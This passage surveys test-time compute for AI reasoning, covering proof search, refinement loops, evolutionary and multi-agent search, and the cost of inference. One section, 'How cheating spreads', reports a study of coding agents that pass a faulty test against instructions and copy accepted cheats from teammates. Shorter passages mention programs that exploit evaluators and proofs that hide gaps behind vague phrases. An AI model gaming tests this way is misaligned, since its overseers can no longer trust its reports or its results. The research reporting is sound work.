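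AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, gets that estimate from a network with 3 billion weights. The network proposes tactics and predicts how many more the proof will need. At state s, the search picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s)·π(a|s)^(1/τ)·√(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

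N counts visits as before, and the sum runs over all tactics b tried at s. The network gives tactic a the probability π(a|s), the temperature τ controls how strongly that probability affects the bonus, and c(s) grows slowly with the number of visits. Q(s, a) is γ^(m − 1), where m is the estimated number of tactics left and γ is a constant below 1, so tactics with shorter expected proofs score higher. If τ = 1, an untried tactic with ten times the probability of another untried tactic gets ten times the bonus.

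Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need proofs. AlphaProof then favours the subgoal that looks hardest, since work on the others is wasted if that one fails.

AlphaProof can also keep training during the test. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, and AlphaProof trains on them before and during its attempt at the original. The table separates this from search with fixed weights and gives computation as time on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

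| Computation per problem | Weights | Past olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Fixed | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | Fixed | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days | Changed during the test | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days | Changed during the test | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With fixed weights, 360 times as much search added 10 to 12 points. Training during the test added about another 15, but it also used 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search, so the table doesn't show how much of that gain came from changing the weights. The fixed-weight model gained a little over four points for each tenfold increase in search. At that rate, 50 days of search without training would have solved about 52% of the olympiad problems and 48% of the Putnam problems, close to the results with training. The rate might well have fallen, though, and Hubert and colleagues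 report that the extra training often solved problems that more search did not.

AlphaProof's best-known result is from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved three problems and, with a separate geometry system, reached a silver-medal score. This is not a fixed-weight result, because each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Even without this extra training, its search relied on about 80,000 TPU-days of earlier reinforcement learning. The final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 rounds of search, a level that earlier versions could not reach with far more rounds.

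Later systems combined proof search with general language models. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems by adding informal reasoning to a search in Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) identifies this search as Monte Carlo tree search. In AlphaProof Nexus, language-model agents edit proof sketches that have gaps, and an evolutionary search chooses which sketches to develop. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the agents can call AlphaProof's tree search on individual gaps. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences.

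### A simple loop instead of a search

By October 2026, strong reasoning models no longer needed an outside search to do well in Lean. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave a model a file with the statement to prove, tools for searching Lean's library, and an error report after every edit. The program kept the model working, with summaries of earlier failures, until a checker accepted the proof or the money ran out. It did not impose a search tree or a division into lemmas.

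On five open Erdős problems, h1 gave better results for the money than the full AlphaProof Nexus system with the same language model. Five problems is a small sample, but a comparison on the 672 problems of PutnamBench also favored h1. With the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 of them at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof as a network of lemmas and assigns an agent to each, solved 597 with the same model at $1.47 per problem, using four attempts and starting from informal proofs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also settled eight problems listed as open.

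Some simple loops worked better than others. On a hundred PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in an older loop but overtook it in h1 at the same budget. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to more efficient tool use and reuse of text the model had already processed.

These results are stronger evidence against using a separate search program than against checking partial solutions. In h1, Lean still tests each partial proof and lists the remaining goals, the kind of feedback that let the ten-step example use so little compute. The language model now does the rest of the search, including deciding when to abandon an approach and what to try next.

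## Attempts that build on one another

The h1 loop gives the model summaries of its earlier failures, so its attempts are not independent and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k no longer applies. If p_i is the chance that attempt i succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed, then

P(at least one of k attempts is correct) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k)

Suppose the first attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success. Ten independent attempts, each with that chance, include at least one correct answer 65% of the time. If the model learns from each failure and its chance rises by five percentage points per attempt, the figure is 98%. If the later attempts mostly repeat the first one's mistake and have only a 2% chance each, it is 25%.

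### Refinement loops

In a refinement loop, a model writes a solution, criticises it and repairs it. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one to bring publicly available models to gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Their loop has six steps:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
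2. The model reviews its solution and improves it.
3. The model, now prompted as a strict grader, lists the solution's critical errors and the gaps in its reasoning.
4. The model can go over this list and delete mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution, and the program returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution that passes five checks out of five, and rejects one that keeps having serious problems.

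Part of the benefit comes from having more tokens for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request and almost always used them all in step 1, so step 2 let it continue.

The loop solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose one for grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. The comparison probably overstates the loop's advantage, because Huang and Yang ran the loop an unstated number of times per problem and did not match the amount of computation between the two methods. MathArena later ran the loop itself on a 2025 contest for university students, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it.

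Requiring five clean checks makes the loop strict. If each check misses a fatal error 30% of the time, all five miss it 0.2% of the time, while a correct proof that passes each check 90% of the time passes all five 59% of the time. These figures assume that the checks fail independently, but a model may overlook the same error every time.

A proof checker gives more dependable criticism. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a system that revises proofs using Lean's error messages and its own summaries. It proved one problem from the 2022 IMO with a budget equal to 64 to 256 complete attempts. Without revision, the same problem took 8,192 independent attempts, at least 32 times as many.

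### MaxProof

In *MaxProof*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a larger loop around MiniMax-M3, a model trained to write, check and repair proofs. The weights stay fixed while the loop runs. The program first samples 32 proofs and has the model check each one four times, keeping each proof's lowest score and the criticism that came with it. It then picks four high-scoring proofs that differ from one another and has the model revise each in two ways. A "patch" fixes the listed errors, and a "rewrite" tries another route to the result.

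The program checks the eight new proofs in the same way and repeats the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if two proofs get full marks. The model then compares the top four proofs in pairs and submits the winner. A full run produces 112 proofs and 448 checks.

The program keeps the lowest score because a flawed proof with a high score would become the starting point for later proofs. MiniMax had seen this problem while training an earlier model against a single judge. That model's proofs grew to about three times their original length, and it began writing phrases like "it can be shown" at the hard steps.

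MaxProof raised M3's score from 27 to 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The round-by-round scores help separate the effect of refinement from that of sampling 32 proofs.

| Contest | Best of the first 32 proofs | Best proof after refinement | Proof submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 24 | 35 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | 36 | 40 | 36 |

On the IMO, refinement added 11 points. On one problem, the best of the first 32 proofs scored 1 out of 7, and patches that filled in a vague induction step brought it to full marks by the fourth round. On the USAMO, the first 32 proofs were already enough to reach the final score, though a note in the paper dates one of the perfect proofs to the fourth round. Refinement produced a better proof of problem 2, worth 6 points, but a proof worth 2 was selected in the final comparison.

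Chen and colleagues argue that sampling 32 proofs alone would add far less than 10 points. Their table doesn't support this for the USAMO, at least if a perfect judge chose among the proofs. The scales are also uncertain, because the best of 32 IMO proofs scored below the 27 points for a single attempt, which should not happen. Keeping the lowest of several scores may explain the low best-of-32 result.

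Refinement also needs a promising first attempt. On problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, the first 32 proofs all scored zero, and so did the proofs from the ten rounds of refinement that followed. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) got the same result with a model of 30 billion weights in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*. Huang and Yang's loop raised the IMO score from 21 to 35 but did not solve problem 6.

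### Evolutionary search

When a program can score the results, a loop can run for thousands of rounds without relying on a model's judgment. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, FunSearch from Google DeepMind. FunSearch paired a pretrained language model with an evaluator, a program that scores the programs the model writes. It improved on the best known results for important open problems.

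AlphaEvolve, its successor, can work on code in any programming language. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describe how it works. A user supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator. In each round, the system

1. picks one or more good programs from its database and puts them in a prompt
2. has the language model write a change, which produces a new program
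3. runs the new program and has the evaluator score it
4. adds the program and its score to the database, ranks the entries by score and variety, and deletes some if the database is full

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) gives hundreds to thousands as the usual number of rounds. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve also evolved programs that searched for mathematical constructions rather than being the answer themselves. The evaluator gave each program a fixed time to search and scored the best construction it found, so one call to the language model could lead to a great many trials that each took little compute.

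This kind of search can converge too early, when descendants of one good program fill the database and crowd out other ideas. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps separate populations, called islands, which evolve largely apart. It can also keep the best programs of different lengths or complexity, even if they score lower than the overall best.

A fault in the evaluator does more damage when attempts build on one another than in independent sampling, because a program that exploits the fault gets a high score and the system then bases more programs on it. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering*, has a second agent read each candidate and reject any that exploit the evaluator.

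The scores also have to distinguish between failures. If the evaluator gives every incomplete program a zero, the scores don't show which one is closest to working, and the search has little to build on.

### Agents that share a workspace

In evolutionary search, a fixed procedure determines which earlier attempts each new one builds on. Agents can also choose for themselves by reading one another's notes. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave identical agents the same task and a shared folder, with no manager and no assigned roles. Each agent claimed a different approach, then posted its results and failures to a common log. The agents had instructions to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and to keep some variation of their own.

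Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and each game has between six and ten levels. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes a game. (Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on these games.)

| Number of agents | Games solved by at least one independent agent | Games solved by a team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
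|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

A team of agents did as well as at least four times as many independent agents. The gain in computation was smaller because agents in a team write more. Independent agents needed 3.8 times as many output tokens to match a team of three, and 4.9 times as many to match a team of five.

These multiples depend heavily on a few games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at all, and two of those produced more than four-fifths of their successes. On one of the two, LP85, teams of five finished in 65% of their tries, while no single agent finished in 64 tries. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves did not finish it either.

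Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a model of a task that has several stages. Let X_ij be the time agent i needs for stage j. Without communication, one agent has to complete every stage, so the fastest of k agents takes

T_best = min_i Σ_j X_ij

If agents share each advance as soon as they make it, only the fastest agent at each stage matters:

T_team = Σ_j min_i X_ij

Suppose one agent needs 1 hour for the first stage and 9 for the second, while another needs 8 and 2. Each takes 10 hours alone, but if each does only the stage it is faster at, together they take 1 + 2 = 3 hours.

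The difference grows with the number of stages. For example, a task might have ten stages, each of which takes an agent an hour on average, with exponentially distributed times. Within five hours, at least one of five independent agents finishes the task 15% of the time, while a team of five finishes it more than 99.9% of the time. If the team's members copy one another so closely that they amount to two separate searchers, the team's figure falls to 54%. If they all follow the same path, it falls to 3%, below the 15% for five independent agents.

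The model assumes that agents can recognise each advance and pass it on without effort. Park and colleagues give an example of agents passing on advances in practice. They had 20 teams of three agents, and 60 agents working alone, write programs to fit irregular pieces into the smallest possible box. In one team, an agent suggested placing each piece where it touches the most neighbours, but its own version was slow and hardly improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the message in the log and made it fast enough to search more thoroughly. A third then counted contact with the walls of the box as well. The team scored 0.945, against 0.883 for the best of the agents working alone and 0.894 for the previous record.

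### When independent agents do better

On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents did better than communicating agents until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. When a team of five agents had to share the number of moves normally given to one, it did worse than a single agent on both games tested.

Two independent agents also did slightly better than a team of two on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A single agent solved 52.5% of the tasks on average and a team of two solved 60.7%, while 62.4% were solved by at least one of two independent agents. The gap between the team and the independent agents is only one or two tasks, but it fits the model, because the official check runs only after the agents finish, and the feedback they get along the way may not show which partial solution is better. If the agents can't recognise an intermediate advance,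 the task effectively has one stage, and T_team equals T_best.

Copying can make a team of agents less likely to succeed. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, and copying reduces k agents to the equivalent of g independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 1 − (1 − p)^k to 1 − (1 − p)^g. With p = 0.1, ten agents that amount to three independent attempts succeed 27% of the time instead of 65%.

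According to Park and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), coordinated agents found more software vulnerabilities than independent ones, but they also used more tokens and searched more code. In the code that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

### Several small teams

A user can combine communication with independent sampling by running several teams of agents and keeping the best result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 12 tasks, including fast code for graphics chips and formal proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and a program scored every submission. Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The researchers also ran a single team of 100 on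 four of the tasks, and the ten teams beat it on all four.

If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above it. On one machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best scores are

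- for 100 agents, 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- for ten teams of ten, 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The teams benefit less from selection, but their higher average more than makes up for it. The measured advantage was 17%, compared with the 13% this calculation predicts. The same method correctly predicted whether teams or individuals would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

A single team of 100 agents gets no benefit from selection, because it produces only one result. Average scores also fell on all four tasks when team size rose from 64 to 100 agents. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, and the copying that spreads a good idea through a small team can make a large team settle on a single approach. The forum may have contributed to the drop, because its index in the largest teams listed only the newest and unread posts. Wang and colleagues ran each large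 team size only one to five times per task, so the size at which teams stop improving is uncertain.

Teams did worse with a manager, an agent that assigned the work and through which the others had to communicate. They scored below independent agents on all three tasks shown. Workers had to wait for the manager, and discoveries spread only if the manager passed them on.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

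The largest known case of communicating agents is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid initially at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force, which settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, about 48,000 tokens per message. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

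According to the outline OpenAI has published, the agents worked in groups of different sizes and could message only members of their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the equations always behave well, and others tried to prove that they do not. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The winning group received one of these prompts.

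Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours had found a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, an easier problem that leaves out viscosity. This success led OpenAI to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution.

The account doesn't describe how agents within a group divided the work, which of them could read which messages, or how often they copied one another. It also doesn't compare the run with independent agents or smaller groups. The run therefore shows that a very large group can solve a famous problem, but not how much communication helped or whether the solution required 10,000 agents.

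OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through, so the weights were not fixed for the whole run. Staff made important choices, such as where to move agents and when to combine ideas. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" on a call with reporters. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, though the internal model's actual cost is unknown.

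The agents also built on human work. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleges that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of their progress. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI acknowledged that the Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method but denied that the pair's work had influenced it.

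### How cheating spreads

A shared record spreads bad solutions as easily as good ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents with fixed weights programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. Agents could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the test, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

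Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied by model. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it contained one. For GPT-5.6-terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

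In one experiment with teams, a third of the agents cheated before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out.

Catching the cheat afterwards helped only partly. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. The label seems to work as permission, but the cheat also shows agents a method, and only code that cheated could pass the faulty test.

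On hard problems, even rare cheating lowers the precision ceiling, and copying lowers it much further. If agents solve a problem honestly 4% of the time and cheat 94% of the time, only about 1 in 25 accepted answers is honest.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid connected 256 agents in networks where each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the cheat was planted, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

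Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In teams where the cheat had no label, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Removing rejected work from the record would probably protect a team better than labelling it, since agents rarely cheated when the record was empty and the instructions didn't mention acceptance. But it would also remove honest failures, such as the slow first version of the packing idea that another agent turned into a record-setting result.

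## What the same money buys as inference gets cheaper

At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem would cost about $6.5 million. If that price fell a thousandfold, a university department could pay for such a run. How fast it will fall depends on what one means by the price of inference, because people use the phrase for three different things:

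- the *token price*, which is what providers charge for a million tokens from the models currently on sale
- the *performance price*, which is the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score with any model
- the *fixed-weight price*, which is the cost of running one unchanged model

Only the fixed-weight price shows how many more attempts the same money will buy from a frozen model. The performance price falls much faster, partly because new, smaller models keep matching older, larger ones. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored about 33% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. In December 2024 a much smaller model, Phi 4, scored 53% for $0.12, according to data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The performance price fell more than 300-fold in those 21 months, but the price of running GPT-4 did not fall by that much.

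### Token prices

GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2020, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, cost $0.10 in February 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models into three tiers and fitted an exponential decline to each. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, but the flagship tier showed no clear decline. GPT-6 Astra's price works out at about $50 per million tokens, not far below GPT-3's $60.

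Du's fits are loose. Time explains only 19% of the variation in the economy tier and 31% in the middle tier. Du also sorted the models into tiers partly by price, which hides some of the decline because a model that gets cheap enough moves to a lower tier.

Token prices can also mislead because models differ in how many tokens they use per answer. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens to reason through a question, each answer costs five times as much.

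### The price of a given score

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. For several score levels on each of six benchmarks, it listed every model that was cheaper than all earlier models with at least that score. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price against release date. It used token prices and left out reasoning models, which write many more tokens.

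Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, got much lower figures by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest token prices on the market at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond they had 138 prices for 93 models. They fitted

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁·log(score / (1 − score)) + β₂·t

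where t is time in years. For a fixed score, the price then falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main fits use only best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open models only | Open models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
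| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32.2× | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in price at a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate technical progress, they used open models, which anyone can run, so competition should keep prices near the cost of serving them. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute the remaining fall, about a factor of 3 a year, to algorithmic progress.

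The figure of 3 is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43, which assumes that the cost of computation falls by 30% a year. But the Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave about 3.5 for algorithms. The choice of models matters more. When the fit included all open models, the price of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is no more than hardware alone would explain.

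Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's: they count the extra tokens that newer models write, their data start later, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The extra tokens matter mainly for reasoning models. Among the models Epoch AI studied, the cost of whole benchmark runs fell about as fast as token prices. The later start doesn't explain much by itself, since Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024, by a median factor of 200 a year.

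A slowdown in 2025 may explain more. Du's productivity index, which compares the quality of models with their prices, rose about fourfold during 2024 and by less than 4% over the following year. Epoch AI's data end in early 2025, and some of its steepest trends cover only a few months. The price of the cheapest model that matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond fell from $6.00 to $0.18 in under eight months, a 33-fold drop that becomes more than 250-fold if extrapolated to a full year.

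While the performance price fell, the cost of running the best model of the day on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. For example, if inference gets 10 times cheaper but a new record takes 100 times as much inference, the record costs 10 times as much.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that high inference costs may not last, since the dollar cost of a given capability falls quickly. This is a good argument for someone who can switch to a newer model, but it applies much less to a model whose weights stay fixed.

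### What users pay for an unchanged model

Even the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms includes improvements that a frozen model can't use. They count better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), all of which require new weights. They also count better serving software, which does help a frozen model, but their price data can't separate the two kinds of gain.

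Companies that own their models seldom cut the price of one already on sale. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such cut in their data, and *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a LessWrong post, reports the same pattern. But OpenAI had cut GPT-3's price from $60 to $20 by September 2022, and in July 2026 it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% while leaving the price of Sol, the family's flagship, unchanged.

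Many providers compete to serve the popular open models, but *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that list prices rarely changed over 43 days among providers of the same models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that list prices for popular models cluster, while speeds differ widely.

Over longer periods, the price of an unchanged open model can rise or fall. In Epoch AI's data, the price of Llama 2 7B fell from $0.20 per million tokens in December 2023 to $0.13 in April 2024. But Gundlach and colleagues also saw some older models get more expensive, generally because the cheapest providers had stopped offering them.

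A provider's costs may be well below its prices. The provider Crusoe charged $5.40 per million output tokens for the open reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) estimates that those tokens cost Crusoe at most $2.96, assuming recent chips and up-to-date software. Du makes a similar point about reasoning models in general. DeepSeek R1 launched at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15, so much of o1's price was probably profit margin.

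### Why the same weights get cheaper to run

To generate a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. When a provider batches many requests together, one read of the weights produces a token for every request. This lowers the cost per token, but each user's text appears more slowly. *DeepSeek debrief 128 days later*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes providers deliberately accepting slower output to reduce the cost per token.

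Brown and colleagues point out that repeated sampling suits large batches. A hundred attempts at one problem can fill much of a batch, and nobody is reading them as they are generated.

Attempts at the same problem also share a prompt, so the chips can process it once and reuse the stored results for every attempt. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Suppose the prompt has 20,000 tokens, each answer has 1,000, and the prices are $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A hundred attempts cost $7.50 without caching and about $2.15 with it. Agents save less from the shared prompt because their attempts soon diverge, though each attempt can still cache its own history.

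Storing weights at lower numerical precision gives the chips less data to read. Rounding each weight from 8 bits to 4, for example, halves the size of the file. Rounding also changes the model slightly, so the success rate p can change. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly lower at 4 bits than at 8 on GSM8K, but that benchmark is now so easy that most of the damage would not show up in the score. Anyone planning thousands of attempts at hard problems should measure p again after rounding.

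Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one reading of the large model's weights. A small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If the small model proposes three tokens and each has an 80% chance of being accepted if the earlier ones were, one pass yields an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 ≈ 3 tokens.

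Some models, including DeepSeek R1, have extra parts that make the proposals without a second model. In one of their test setups, Patel and colleagues used these parts to cut the cost of R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, with no significant loss of accuracy. The gain shrinks in large batches because checking proposals relies on spare arithmetic capacity, which a large batch already uses, so the savings from batching and from proposals don't multiply.

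Better chips can make a larger difference. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of a million tokens from R1 on two generations of Nvidia hardware, the H100 and the newer GB200 NVL72. Brackets show the number of requests in progress at once.

| Speed for each user | H100 | GB200 NVL72 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens per second | $0.59 (95) | $0.082 (1,554) | 7× |
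| 77 tokens per second | $1.45 (31) | $0.091 (588) | 16× |
| 100 tokens per second | $2.18 (16) | $0.11 (333) | 20× |

Three years of improvement at 1.3 times a year would give a factor of only 2.2. The newer system does so much better partly because it links 72 chips with very fast connections, so they can split up a large model like R1 efficiently. H100s have such connections only in groups of eight. Smaller models would probably gain less.

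Inference also gets cheaper on the same chips as software improves. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* tracks what it costs to serve several open models, and in November 2026 it compared 11 of these costs with results from 30 to 60 days earlier on the same hardware. Ten had fallen by 21% to 81%, and one had risen by 7%.

Such gains probably won't continue for long on any one chip. In early 2026 Patel and colleagues found that R1's throughput on the B200, then fairly new, had doubled at some speeds since October 2025. In one of their setups on the older H200, throughput hadn't changed in four months, because the software was already close to the chip's limit.

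### Chip rents have risen

SemiAnalysis's cost figures are for a very large company that owns its chips, but rental prices have risen. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand from coding agents and other uses exceeded supply. The median advertised rate was $3.53 an hour by mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

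Rents rose most for the newest chips. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, puts the median on-demand rent for chips released since 2024 at $2.12 an hour in October 2024 and $5.45 in November 2026. The mix of chips on offer changed between those dates, so some of the rise may come from better hardware. Rents for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

At these rents, newer hardware saves much less. SemiAnalysis assumes $1.86 an hour for a GB200 chip and $1.17 for an H100. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for a B200, a chip of the same generation as the GB200. If a GB200 rents for about that much and an H100 for $2.74, the sevenfold saving at 54 tokens per second shrinks to about threefold.

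### From price to solved problems

A budget of B dollars buys k = B/c attempts at c dollars each. If the share of problems left unsolved falls as k^(−α), which happens when a benchmark has many nearly impossible problems, that share is proportional to (c/B)^α. Making attempts g times cheaper multiplies the failures by

g^(−α)

The table applies this to some of the price changes above. An exponent of 0.3 is typical of the benchmarks with steeper curves, 0.12 is the estimate for SWE-bench Lite, and 0.05 is roughly the value for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on CodeContests.

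| Change in the price of an attempt | Failures, α = 0.3 | Failures, α = 0.12 | Failures, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% more expensive (H100 contracts, October 2025 to March 2026) | +10% | +4% | +2% |
| 1.3× cheaper (a year of hardware progress) | −8% | −3% | −1% |
| 4.4× cheaper (speculative decoding on R1) | −36% | −16% | −7% |
| 7.2× cheaper (GB200 instead of H100) | −45% | −21% | −9% |
| 10× cheaper | −50% | −24% | −11% |

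If hardware alone made attempts cheaper, by a factor of 1.3 a year, it would take almost nine years to halve the failures on the same budget, even with an exponent of 0.3.

Cheaper attempts help a user who wants the same result for less money much more than one who wants a better result for the same money. If attempts are ten times cheaper, the same coverage costs a tenth as much.

The 5- to 10-fold annual rate from Gundlach and colleagues doesn't belong in the formula because it involves changing models. A new model that matches the old one on a single attempt may do worse or better than it over a hundred attempts.

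The formula also describes coverage, so it assumes that a verifier recognises every correct answer. At the precision ceiling, where wrong answers that pass the check limit verified success, cheaper attempts save money but don't solve more problems.

### Five cheap attempts or one expensive one

In 2024 Brown and colleagues compared the cost of running three models on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite with the same agent software. All three models are now long out of date.

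| Model | Cost per attempt | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | $0.0072 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | $0.13 | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
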